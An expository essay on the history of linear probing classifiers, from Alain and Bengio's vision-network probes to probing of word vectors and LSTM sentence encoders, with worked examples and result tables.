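# The history of linear probing from vision networks to sentence encoders, 2016 to 2018

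## What is a probe?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal vectors to find out what information those vectors make available. For example, a system that translates English into French first turns the English sentence into a long list of numbers, and nobody has specified what each number should stand for. To find out whether the list carries the tense of the main verb, a researcher collects sentences, labels each one "past" or "present", and trains a classifier to predict the label from the numbers alone. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the tense can be recovered from the numbers. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) introduce the method with this same example in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*.

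Probing took shape between 2016 and 2018 in research on image classifiers and on language. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) worked on images and compared their probes to thermometers. Some papers from the period call probes by other names, mainly "diagnostic classifier" and "auxiliary classifier".

### Features and frozen networks

A neural network transforms its input through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of network, each layer multiplies the previous layer's vector by a table of weights, then applies a non-linear function to produce a new vector. The numbers in this vector are the layer's features. Training adjusts the weights to bring the final output closer to the right answer. It does not directly constrain the features in between, so they have no obvious meaning. The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021)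 names this opacity as a main motive for the early probing work.

The network stays frozen while the probe trains, meaning its weights do not change. If the probe's errors could alter the network, the network would change to suit the probe, and the result would describe the altered network instead of the original. Alain and Bengio prevent this by blocking the training signal where the probe attaches.

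### Linear probes and MLP probes

A linear probe computes one score per class. Each score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant called the bias. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For a feature vector h, Alain and Bengio write the probe as softmax(Wh + b), where W holds one row of weights per class and b holds the biases.

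For example, suppose the sentence vector has only two features, h = (2, −1). The weight row for "past" is (1, 0) and the row for "present" is (0, 1), with no bias.

- The score for "past" is 1 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 2.
- The score for "present" is 0 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = −1.
- Softmax needs e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, which add up to 7.76.
- The probability of "past" is 7.39 / 7.76 ≈ 0.95, which leaves about 0.05 for "present".

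In practice, the probe learns its weights from labelled examples by reducing cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct class. For the sentence above, the loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, if the correct label is "past", and about 3.05 if it is "present". Training shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*. If the correct label is "present", one step of size 0.1, with the bias left at zero, changes the "past" row to about (0.81, 0.10) and the "present" row to about (0.19, 0.90). This raises the probability of "present" from 0.05 to 0.11. Training repeats such steps over many sentences until the weights settle. A linear probe's loss has no false minima in which training could get stuck, so a poor score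 is unlikely to be due to the starting weights.

With its original weights, the toy probe chooses "past" whenever the first feature is larger than the second. On a graph of the two features, the two classes lie on either side of a straight line. With more features the line becomes a flat surface, but a linear probe's boundary cannot curve. Linear separability is the degree to which a flat boundary can separate the classes.

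A linear probe cannot separate every arrangement of classes. Suppose sentences are in the past tense when the two features have the same sign, and in the present tense when the signs differ. The past-tense sentences then fill two opposite corners of the graph paper, and no straight line can separate them from the present-tense ones. The features fully determine the tense, but a linear probe cannot extract it, whereas a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) can. An MLP probe has at least one hidden layer between the features and the class scores. It computes several weighted sums of the features, passes each through a non-linear function, and computes the scores from the results. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used a hidden layer of 1,000 units. Conneau and colleagues chose between 50, 100 and 200 units for most of their tasks. An MLP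 probe's results are harder to interpret, because the probe can compute more of the answer itself.

### The procedure

A probing experiment runs as follows.

1. Choose a network that somebody has already trained on some task.
2. Freeze its weights.
3. Run a set of inputs through it and store the vectors from the layer of interest.
4. Label each input with the property in question, such as the tense of the main verb.
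5. Train the probe to predict the label from the stored vector. The probe never has access to the input itself.
6. Measure the probe's accuracy on held-out inputs, meaning inputs that played no part in its training. A probe can simply memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on those says little.
7. Compare the result with a baseline.

In Belinkov's notation, f is the original model, and f_l(x) is the vector that layer l of the model produces for an input x. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a prediction of the property z. In the opening example, f is the translation system, x is an English sentence and z is its tense. The model and the probe are trained separately, usually on different data. The probing score depends on both rounds of training and the data used in each, and researchers disagree about how much it shows about f alone.

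A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The simplest comparison is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained probes to sort sentences into eight bands of length. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, but some bands held more sentences than others, and always naming the largest one was right 20.1% of the time. A probe with 50% accuracy would be well above that baseline, but on a tense task with equal numbers of past and present sentences, 50% is what always giving one label would score. A more demanding comparison is with an untrained encoder, a copy of the network with random weights, because any accuracy the probe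 reaches there can't come from what the network learned.

### How a network turns a sentence into a vector

Image classifiers usually take inputs of a fixed size, but sentences vary in length. A language network therefore has an encoder, which turns any number of words into vectors that a probe can use. A single fixed-length vector for a whole sentence is called a sentence embedding. The simplest way to make one is to average the vectors of the individual words. This method, known as a bag of vectors (Adi and colleagues call it CBOW), discards word order.

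Most of the encoders in the early probing studies were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and combines each word's vector with its hidden state, the vector from the previous step. Plain recurrent networks tend to lose information about distant words. In *RNNs and LSTMs*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate the problem with "The flights the airline was canceling were full", where the network must retain the plural "flights" past the singular "airline" to predict "were". An LSTM therefore keeps a second vector, the context, and controls it with gates. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector element by element, so values near 0 erase and values near 1 preserve. One gate removes old information from the context, another adds new information, and a third controls how much of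 the context passes into the hidden state.

The hidden state at each word reflects only that word and the ones before it. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, adds a second LSTM that reads the sentence backwards, and joins the two hidden states at each word into one longer vector.

That still leaves one vector per word, and there are two common ways to reduce these to a single embedding. Last-state pooling keeps only the final hidden state. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each dimension across all words. If a three-word sentence has the hidden states (0.2, −1.0), (0.9, 0.1) and (−0.3, 0.4), then last-state pooling gives (−0.3, 0.4) and max pooling gives (0.9, 0.4). BiLSTM encoders that use these methods are called BiLSTM-last and BiLSTM-max. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) trained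 seven kinds of encoder on the same data, and BiLSTM-max transferred best to other tasks.

### What the encoders were trained to do

The information an encoder keeps about a sentence may depend on the task it was trained on. Five training objectives recur in the probing literature.

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, translated English sentences into French with two LSTMs, an encoder and a decoder. The decoder's only information about the English sentence was the encoder's last hidden state, a vector of 8,000 numbers. After training, a researcher can discard the decoder and keep the encoder. Later translation systems often add attention, which lets the decoder also use the encoder's hidden states for individual words.

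**Autoencoding.** The set-up is the same, but the decoder has to reproduce the input sentence. No translations or labels are necessary.

In a **skip-thought** model, the decoder has to produce the sentences before and after the encoded one. In *Skip-Thought Vectors* (2015), Kiros, Zhu and colleagues trained such a model on 74 million sentences from novels. One of their examples has three short sentences, in which the narrator returns home, notices the cat outside on the steps, and finds this odd. The network has to predict the first and third sentences from the vector for the second.

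In language modelling, the network predicts each word from the words before it. It has no separate decoder and receives a training signal at every word. A network that read in both directions would already have processed the word it had to predict, so Zhang and Bowman trained a forward and a backward model separately and joined their hidden states afterwards.

In **natural language inference**, the network receives two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For instance, a sentence saying that a man is typing on a stenography machine contradicts one saying that he isn't operating a stenograph. In 2017, Conneau and colleagues used 570,000 sentence pairs that people had written and labelled. The encoder turns each sentence into a separate vector, and a classifier receives both vectors, their element-by-element product and their absolute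 difference.

### Why usefulness was not enough

Before probing, researchers usually judged a sentence embedding by testing it on downstream tasks, which are applications such as sentiment classification or paraphrase detection. Kiros and colleagues did this in a way already very close to probing: they froze their encoder, extracted vectors and trained linear models on them for eight tasks. They chose linear models partly so that the results would reflect the vectors more than the classifier. Probing differs in that its labels record a simple property of the sentence, such as its length, rather than something a user might want to know, such as whether a reviewer liked a film.

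Adi and colleagues objected that downstream comparisons are too coarse. These comparisons rank embeddings but reveal little about what kind of information each one holds, so they offer no general lesson for the next design. Conneau and colleagues added in 2018 that a system can get the right answer on a complex task in too many ways. When it correctly marks "A movie that doesn't aim too high, but it doesn't need to" as a subjective opinion, it is hard to tell how it did so, and it may have used a shortcut. Conneau and colleagues cited Lai and Hockenmaier, who found that merely checking for explicit negation words gave good accuracy on one widely used inference test. An embedding could do well on that test while holding very little information about what the sentences mean.

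These seem to me good reasons to want a second kind of measurement, though hardly reasons to give up the first.

Anyone choosing an encoder for an application still needs to know how well it performs in that application. Probing is also limited, as Belinkov points out, because the researcher must decide in advance which property to look for and needs data labeled for it, so other information in the vectors is not measured.

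## What did Alain and Bengio measure inside vision networks?

Alain and Bengio measured how well a linear classifier could predict the class of an image from the features at each layer of a network. They wanted to know what the layers between input and output contribute. According to information theory, no layer can add information about the class.

### Information cannot grow with depth

Entropy, H(X), measures how uncertain a quantity X is. If half the photographs in a collection contain a lion, the uncertainty about whether the next one does is one bit. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X, or H(X) − H(X|Y). Now suppose that a network computes Z from Y alone, so that X can affect Z only through Y. In the usual notation this is X → Y → Z, and the data processing inequality holds:

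I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof is short. There are two ways to split up the information that Y and Z together give about X:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Z adds no information about X once Y is known, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. The last term, I(X;Y|Z), cannot be negative, so I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z).

In an image classifier, the first layer's features cannot hold more information about the correct label than the pixels do, the second layer's cannot hold more than the first's, and so on to the last layer. Yet a linear classifier does well on the last layer's features and very badly on the raw pixels of photographs.

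Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a dump of the image file as rows of digits and letters. The dump holds at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person escape the lion in time. Similarly, a network's layers change how easy the information is to use.

In the earlier case, the label depends on whether two features have the same sign, and no straight line can separate the classes. Suppose a layer turns the features x₁ and x₂ into |x₁ + x₂| and |x₁ − x₂|. The points (2, 1) and (−2, −1), whose signs match, both become (3, 1), while (2, −1) and (−2, 1) both become (1, 3). The first new feature is larger than the second exactly when the signs matched, so a straight line now separates the classes. The layer has added no information. It has lost some, since (3, 1) could have come from (2, 1) or (−2, −1), but the label doesn't depend on what was lost.

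Alain and Bengio proposed replacing the everyday notion of information with "immediate suitability for a linear classifier". Unlike mutual information, this quantity can rise from one layer to the next, so researchers can ask whether it rises suddenly or gradually.

Alain and Bengio name two forerunners in vision research. In *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011) measured how well each layer's representation suited the classification problem. They used kernels, functions that score how similar two inputs are, and found that the fit improved layer after layer. So the main pattern in the probe results was not new, although the linear probe is a much simpler tool.

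*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that copied the early layers of one image classifier into another and retrained the layers above them on different classes. Early layers worked well for either set of classes, while later ones were more specific to the original set. Alain and Bengio cite the finding that the change from general to specific features is spread over several layers. The experiment did not measure linear separability, because the retrained part usually had several layers.

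### A probe at every layer

Each layer k, with features h_k, has its own copy of the linear probe described earlier:

f_k(h_k) = softmax(W h_k + b)

Each layer's probe has its own weights W and bias b. The probes are trained to predict the same labels as the network, whereas in most of the later language studies the probe's labels had little to do with the encoder's training.

Backpropagation trains a network by sending an error signal backwards from the output to adjust the weights. Alain and Bengio use a built-in TensorFlow function to keep the probe's error signal out of the network, so training the probe doesn't change the network's weights. In their diagrams, they mark the blocked connection with the symbol for a diode, a component that lets current through in only one direction.

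A probe does not affect the network, so a researcher can attach one while the network is still training. The result describes the network only at that moment. For a finished network, it is faster to compute all the features once and save them. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through ResNet-50, a large image classifier, but could read the saved features of 6,000 images per second from a hard drive.

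Alain and Bengio had two reasons to keep the probe linear. One is that an image classifier ends in a linear classifier, so all the earlier layers serve to prepare data for it. A linear probe tests how well a linear classifier can use the output of each layer.

The other reason is that a linear probe's loss is convex, meaning that its value midway between any two settings of the weights is never above the average of its values at those settings. Such a loss can't have a second, higher minimum where training could get stuck. This matters because, as Alain and Bengio write, the concept of a probe makes sense only if the probe is the best possible linear classifier, or very close to it.

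Several people had suggested probes with more than one layer. Alain and Bengio replied in the 2018 version of their paper that training such probes would no longer be a convex problem and that it was "premature" to use them. Such probes would also invite the odd idea of placing a probe inside a probe. Language researchers mostly disagreed in practice, and whether linear or multi-layer probes are better is still disputed.

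The guarantee from convexity covers only the loss on the probe's training examples, which a probe with many weights may memorise. In one set of experiments, Alain and Bengio ended training early, using 10,000 held-out images to decide when to stop. This is sensible, but a probe stopped early is no longer exactly the best linear fit to its training data.

### One paper in two versions

The October 2016 version contains only small networks. Alain and Bengio had wanted to include Inception, a large image classifier, and had trained it for two to three weeks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They saved a copy of the network every hour, then realised they couldn't train about 20 probes for every copy. The 2018 version keeps two of the small networks and adds results for Inception v3 and ResNet-50. It also makes a general claim about depth, based largely on the two added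 networks.

Alain and Bengio's paper was a workshop poster at the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), not a main-conference paper. ICLR's *Workshop Poster Sessions* (2017) lists it as poster W13 on the afternoon of Monday, 24 April. The ML Anthology index lists the venue only as ICLR 2017 and includes the abstract of the 2018 version, so a reader who relies on it would wrongly conclude that the ResNet-50 results appeared at the main conference a year before the version that reports them.

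### What the small networks showed

The first experiment in the 2016 version used an untrained network with random weights and 32 layers of 128 units each. The data were random points with 128 coordinates, labelled by which side of a random flat surface they lay on. A linear classifier can solve this task perfectly from the raw data, and a probe on the input had almost zero error. The error rose with depth towards 0.50, the rate for random guessing. Alain and Bengio averaged the result over 100 such datasets and checked that the numbers in the last layer had not become too small for the computer to handle.

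Alain and Bengio offered a partial explanation for why very deep networks are hard to train. At the start of training, the last layers receive features that are useless for classification, so the error signal they send back is useless too. The researchers called this "garbage forwardprop, garbage backprop".

Layer 32 still held all the information in the input, though it was "garbage" to a linear classifier. Each layer multiplied 128 numbers by a random square table of weights, which is almost always reversible. It then applied a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and in this case halves negative ones. That step is also reversible, so with exact arithmetic, anyone who knew the weights could recover the input from layer 32 and read off the label. Mutual information stayed constant through all 32 layers while linear separability almost disappeared, so the experiment distinguishes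 the two more clearly than the lion example does.

Random layers can also lower probe error. The second network was a small convolutional network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The network had two convolutional layers followed by two ordinary ones, and Alain and Bengio placed probes before and after each step within them. Before any training, when the weights were still random, the probe error on test images fell from 8% to 2% on the way through the network.

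The largest improvement came at the first ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. That makes sense, because the convolution before it computes only weighted sums, which a linear probe could in principle have computed from the pixels itself. The ReLU is the first step that a linear probe can't imitate. In the 32-layer network, the classes were linearly separable at the input, so random layers could only make them less separable. On MNIST, the probe had room to improve, and random non-linear features improved it somewhat.

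The 2% figure illustrates why an untrained network is a hard baseline to beat, since the architecture alone can account for much of a low probe error.

Alain and Bengio's last small experiment was about diagnosis. They built a network for MNIST with 128 layers of 128 units, far deeper than the task needs. In their tests, ordinary training started to fail at about 64 layers, so they tried two remedies.

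Alain and Bengio made an untrainable network trainable by adding a classifier at every sixteenth layer and letting its error signal flow into the network. These classifiers look like probes, but they are meant to change the features rather than just measure them. When Alain and Bengio also probed the network, they found that for most of the training, the probe error fell at each layer before it fell at the next.

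The other remedy was a skip connection that fed the raw input directly into layer 64, along with the output of layer 63. Alain and Bengio hoped that the second half of the network would learn first and that the first half would then become useful. Ordinary training now succeeded, and the loss alone would not have revealed a problem. But probes detected no useful signal in layers 1 to 63, even after long training. The weights in those layers were not zero, but the network had learned to do without them.

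I think this is the most persuasive case for probes in the paper, because it revealed a fault that the usual measurements had missed. But a poor probe score does not prove that a layer's output goes unused, since later layers might extract something from it that a linear classifier cannot. Removing the first 63 layers and measuring the accuracy again would test this more directly.

### ResNet-50 and Inception v3

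Some layers of the large networks had too many features to probe directly. A convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers for each of its filters, and at one point in Inception v3 there are 426,320 features. A linear probe for 1,000 classes would need over 426 million weights there, far more than Inception v3 itself contains. Alain and Bengio had to reduce the number of features first, and they used a different method for each network.

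ResNet-50 consists of 16 blocks, each of which adds a correction to the output of the block before it. For each filter, or channel, Alain and Bengio pooled the grid of values into a single number, so the probe received one feature per channel. The probe's error was 0.94 after the first block, compared with 0.999 for random guessing, and fell to 0.31 after the last. It rose only once in between, from 0.76 to 0.77.

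Alain and Bengio placed 17 probes in Inception v3 and gave each one 1,000 randomly chosen features. They measured the probes' error at four points during two weeks of training. At first every probe was wrong almost every time. By the end, the error fell gradually from the first layers to the last, a progression they describe as "almost perfectly monotonic".

This network also has an auxiliary head, a second classifier on a side branch that its designers added to help with training. During training, the probe at the auxiliary head performed slightly better than the one at the main output.

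Alain and Bengio acknowledge that their random choice of features was not quite fair. The probe received a quarter of the features from a layer that had 4,000, but only about one in 426 from a layer that had 426,320. They point out that 13 of the 17 locations had more than 100,000 features, which makes most of the comparisons roughly equal.

### Is the improvement really monotonic?

The abstract of the 2018 version states that linear separability increases monotonically with depth, never falling from one layer to the next. The discussion section qualifies this with "almost perfectly", which is closer to the evidence. Separability falls at one point in ResNet-50, and it falls slightly at the first ordinary layer of the trained MNIST network, before the activation function. The network with the skip connection is a more serious exception. It trained successfully even though the raw pixels were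 more useful than the features of the next 63 layers.

The two small reversals hardly matter in themselves. Error fell from 0.94 to 0.31, and a rise of 0.01 at a single step does not change that strong trend.

Some of the improvement with depth may also come from the growing size of the probes, which Alain and Bengio do not discuss. In ResNet-50 the number of channels grows from 256 in the first blocks to 2,048 in the last. With one feature per channel and 1,000 classes, the first probe has 257,000 parameters, including biases, and the last has 2,049,000. A linear classifier can often separate classes better simply because it has more features.

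Differences in layer width cannot fully explain the fall in probe error. ResNet-50 changes its number of channels only three times in 16 blocks, and the error also fell between neighbouring blocks of equal width. In Inception v3, every probe had 1,000 features and the trend was much the same. A fairer test of ResNet-50 would reduce every layer to 256 features, or run the same probes on a copy with random weights and compare the two error curves.

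Separability rises steadily from layer to layer, although nothing forces a network to make progress at each one. Alain and Bengio call this pattern "purely an indirect consequence" of the requirement placed on the last layer, and suggest that it deserves deeper investigation.

### Later measurements in image classifiers

To study the role of training, a follow-up by Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, compared normal image classifiers with untrained ones and with others that had to memorise partly random labels. Linear probes for the class improved on held-out images during training.

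Graziani and colleagues also probed networks with six hidden layers for simple properties of handwritten digits, such as their area. These properties were easiest to predict from the first layer. The trend for class labels runs in the opposite direction, so the direction depends on the property being predicted.

*How deep is deep enough?* (2018) introduced a measure of class separation that compares the spread of each class with the distance between classes and needs no probe. On simple image datasets such as MNIST, separation improved steadily with depth in classifiers trained on labels. It also improved over tens of layers in deep belief networks, which learn from images without labels. These networks have no final classifier, so training one cannot be the only cause of the improvement, at least for this measure and such simple data.

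The most exact claim comes from He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*. Their measure, separation fuzziness, divides the variation within classes by the variation between them. Suppose a layer has one feature, with values 1 and 3 for two images of cats and 7 and 9 for two images of dogs. The class averages are 2 and 8, and the overall average is 5. Each image lies 1 away from its class average, so the variation within classes is 1² = 1. Each class average lies 3 away from the overall one, so the variation between classes is 3² = 9. The fuzziness is 1/9, or about 0.11. With many features the same calculation uses matrices:

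D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺)

Here SS_w is the matrix of variation within classes, SS_b⁺ is a generalised inverse of the matrix of variation between classes, and Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal.

He and Su found that in a fully trained classifier each layer multiplies the fuzziness by roughly the same factor ρ, so that after l layers

D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0

In one 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers, and only about 13% of it was left after ten. They saw the same pattern in several architectures, including residual networks when they measured at each block.

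The law concerns the training data and appears only late in training, when the network keeps learning after it already fits its examples. In another 20-layer network, it began to emerge after about 100 passes through the data. Before training, fuzziness can even increase with depth, much as probe error did in the untrained 32-layer network.

The law also doesn't prove the monotonic claim, because fuzziness and probe accuracy are different quantities. If the next layer moves the cats to 1.5 and 2.5 and the dogs to 7.5 and 8.5, the fuzziness falls to about 0.03. But a boundary at 5 classifies every image correctly both before and after the move, so the probe's accuracy doesn't change.

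The gap is clearer in deep linear networks, where the classes become more compact with depth but the best attainable linear probe does not improve. Mathematicians study these networks because they have no non-linear functions and so are easier to analyse. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) proves that the spread within classes shrinks at a geometric rate from layer to layer in such networks, and presents this as a partial explanation for what He and Su saw. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) has a similar result. The best probe cannot improve because every layer of a linear network is only a weighted sum of the input, so a linear classifier on a deep layer can never beat the best one on the raw data.

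### Language models and general-purpose vision models

In the original experiments, the probes had the same task as the network they tested. Large language models learn to predict text, but researchers probe them for many other things, and the last layer is often not the best one to probe.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested the layers of several kinds of language model on 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer outperformed the final one, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%. Skean and colleagues suggest that the final layer can become too specialised for the model's original training objective. Some of these tasks don't use a linear probe, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those for ResNet-50.

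In studies of single properties, probe performance varies across layers in different ways. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), the performance of probes for whether a mathematical problem is solvable typically peaked in the middle-to-late layers, then levelled off or declined slightly. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that the best layers for detecting false statements are between 40% and 90% of a model's depth, though it used MLP probes for this result.

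Other results look more like the original pattern. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), linear probes for the type of task improved steadily with depth in two versions of GPT-2, but a smaller version peaked earlier. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) covers four models that generate text by diffusion, and sentiment became easier to read with depth in most of them. In one, accuracy fell from 81.5% at the first layer measured to 77.8% at layer 4 before it recovered.

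In the largest study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues revisited the original claim by training more than 144,000 linear probes on 15 vision models and nine language models. All were transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, which consists of a series of similar blocks. In eight of the nine language models, probes were more accurate on the output of a block 60% of the way through the model than on the output of the last block, though never by more than 1.3 percentage points. Probing a particular step inside the block at that depth raised the improvement to between 2.0 and 3.5 points. A probe's position within a block can thus matter more than the block's depth, and a curve with one point per block doesn't show this.

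Another experiment by Odonnat and colleagues partly explains the disagreement. They probed a vision model for classes in a new set of images, before and after fine-tuning (further training) on those images. When the new images differed a lot from the original training data, probes on intermediate layers were the most accurate before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose monotonically towards the last layers. Steady improvement with depth therefore seems to be typical of networks probed for the task they were trained on, as ResNet-50 and Inception v3 were. A researcher who probes an encoder for some other property has no good reason to assume that the last layer will give the best results.

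## Did probing in language research grow out of the vision work?

Probing in language research probably did not grow out of the vision work. When Alain and Bengio posted their paper in October 2016, language researchers had been training classifiers on word vectors for at least a year, and Adi and colleagues had posted their study of sentence embeddings that August. Two 2018 papers on LSTM encoders, one by Conneau and colleagues and the other by Zhang and Bowman, do not cite Alain and Bengio. Belinkov, who co-wrote two of the early language papers, says the vision researchers proposed the same idea concurrently.

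The language researchers also had their own reasons for training these classifiers. Some wanted a better way to evaluate word vectors, and others wanted to know whether a translation system learns grammar.

### Word vectors in 2015

A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, derived from the words that tend to appear near it. At a conference in Lisbon in September 2015, researchers presented two studies that trained classifiers on such vectors. Belinkov suggests that these were the first probing studies.

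Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, wanted to compare embedding methods in languages other than English. A linear classifier received the vector of a single word, with no information about the sentence around it. It had to predict one of seven properties:

- the word's part of speech, such as noun or verb
- its gender, case, number or tense
- its grammatical relation to the word it depends on
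- the part of speech of that other word

Köhn ran these tasks on seven languages, including Basque, Hungarian and Polish.

Köhn chose a linear classifier mainly for what it reveals about geometry. It gives each class c a score f_c, and the highest score wins. Suppose it assigns the vectors x and y to the same class c, and let z be a point on the straight line between them, so that z = (1 − λ)x + λy for some λ between 0 and 1. Because the score is linear,

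f_c(z) = (1 − λ) f_c(x) + λ f_c(y)

The same formula holds for every other class. Class c has the highest score at both x and y, so it also has the highest score at z. Each class therefore occupies a single convex region, which contains the whole line between any two of its points. If the classifier is accurate, the nouns, for instance, must lie together in one such region. This claim about linear separability came a year before the vision paper.

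Köhn compared the results with a majority-class baseline and an approximate upper bound, the accuracy of giving each word its most common label. A classifier that receives only a word's vector must sometimes be wrong, because a word like "put" has the same vector in the present and the past tense.

The better embeddings came close to the upper bound on every task. With 200 numbers per word, four methods averaged between 80% and 82% across the tasks, while a fifth, GloVe, averaged about 70%. For part of speech, one common kind of embedding reached 94.4%. An earlier study had grouped similar vectors into clusters and matched each cluster to a part of speech, which gave 81.1% or 85.8%, depending on how many neighbouring words the embedding method used. The number of neighbouring words made no difference in Köhn's test. The clustering may have thrown away information that a linear classifier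 could use.

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, looked for facts about the world instead of grammar. They trained logistic regression models to predict facts about countries and cities from the vectors of their names. The facts came from Freebase, a public database. The data for 260 countries included 707 numeric attributes, such as population, and 247 yes-or-no attributes, such as membership of the World Bank. They tested the models on countries not used in training.

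On the yes-or-no attributes, the models were right 90% of the time, compared with 86% for always giving the more common answer. For the numeric attributes, Gupta and colleagues measured how far each prediction moved a country from its true place in the ranking of all countries. The typical error was 22% of the length of the ranking, compared with 35% for always predicting the average. A model that received the Freebase facts themselves as input still had an error of 14%, so using word vectors gave more than half the improvement that using the facts did.

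The models predicted international calling codes well but did worse than the baseline on ISO numeric country codes. Calling codes follow geography, with those beginning with 2 assigned to Africa and those beginning with 4 to western and northern Europe. The ISO codes are roughly alphabetical, and people do not write differently about a country because of its place in the alphabet.

Gupta and colleagues also showed how much a trained classifier can add to a direct comparison of vectors. The similarity between two cities' vectors had an absolute correlation of only 0.45 with the actual distance between them. When the researchers computed distances from the predicted latitudes and longitudes, the correlation rose to 0.88. The raw vectors put German and Spanish cities much too far apart, an error that disappeared in the predictions.

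Both studies have most of the parts of a probing experiment. But a word embedding is a table with one row per word, so it has no layers to compare, and "put" has the same row in every sentence.

### Syntax in translation encoders

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, probed the inside of a working translation network rather than tables of word vectors. They asked whether a system trained only on pairs of sentences also learns English grammar. Their encoder and decoder were LSTMs with two layers of 1,000 units each. They left out attention so that the encoder had to summarise the whole English sentence in its final vectors. The probes were logistic regression models, so this is one of the few early studies of LSTM encoders whose main classifier results come from linear probes.

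In the opening experiment, Shi and colleagues trained an English-French system, ran 10,000 other English sentences through its encoder and labelled each one by voice, active or passive. They trained a probe on 9,000 of the sentences and tested it on the remaining 1,000.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 82.8% |
| Probe on the English-French encoder | 92.8% |
| Probe on an English autoencoder | 82.7% |

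The probe on the translation encoder made 72 errors in 1,000 sentences, while the baseline made 172. In a test of this size, chance could plausibly shift the result by one or two percentage points, but not by the ten points that separate them.

The result for the autoencoder is more surprising because it reproduced new sentences well, scoring 89 out of 100 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference text. Its decoder could turn most vectors back into something close to the original English, which would show whether the sentence was passive. The vectors must therefore hold a good deal of information about voice, but not in a form that a linear probe can use. Alain and Bengio found the same gap between information and linear separability in their untrained 32-layer network.

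Shi and colleagues then widened the test to five kinds of label and five encoders. Two encoders came from translation systems, one into French and one into German. For an upper bound, they trained a network to turn an English sentence into its parse tree, a diagram of how words group into phrases. For a lower bound, they used two autoencoders, one trained on normal English and one on English with the word order scrambled.

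Three labels described the whole sentence: its voice, its tense (past or non-past) and the sequence of phrases at the top of its parse tree, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. The other two described single words: the part of speech, with 45 classes, and the type of the smallest phrase containing the word, with 24 classes.

For voice and tense, probes on the translation encoders and on the parser reached about 95%, while those on the autoencoders barely differed from the majority baseline. On the other three labels, every encoder beat the baseline, but the translation encoders did far better than the autoencoders. The target language, French or German, made little difference.

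Part of speech and phrase type were easier to predict from the lower layer, while the sentence-level labels, especially tense, were easier to predict from the upper one. Shi and colleagues concluded that local features stay in the lower layer and more global information tends to be stored in the upper layer. Two layers provide limited evidence for a general rule, but the results do show that the best layer depends on the label.

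They also tested how many units carry each property. After training a probe on all 1,000 units, they removed those with the smallest weights, retrained the probe and repeated this until ten were left. For voice and tense, ten units did almost as well as 1,000. For part of speech in the translation encoders, accuracy dropped sharply, which suggests that this information is spread over many units. Some of the drop may be because 45 classes are hard to separate with ten numbers. But the drop was much smaller in the parser's lower layer, with the same 45 classes, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation.

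### Decoding whole parse trees

Shi and colleagues wanted to find out how much of a sentence's structure the encoders preserved. Because logistic regression cannot output a tree, they froze each encoder and trained a new LSTM decoder to write out the parse tree as a string of brackets and labels. They warned that such a decoder is highly non-linear and can produce much of the tree's structure on its own, so they relied more on comparisons between encoders than on the individual scores.

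| What the encoder was trained to do | F1 score | Edit distance | Part-of-speech accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce scrambled English | 46.64 | 34.43 | 54.32% |
| Reproduce normal English | 59.35 | 31.25 | 68.03% |
| Translate into German | 80.34 | 17.11 | 85.30% |
| Translate into French | 79.27 | 17.77 | 87.09% |
| Parse English | 89.61 | 11.50 | 96.00% |

The F1 score combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases that the decoder found. Edit distance is the average number of nodes one would have to insert, delete or rename to correct a tree, so lower is better.

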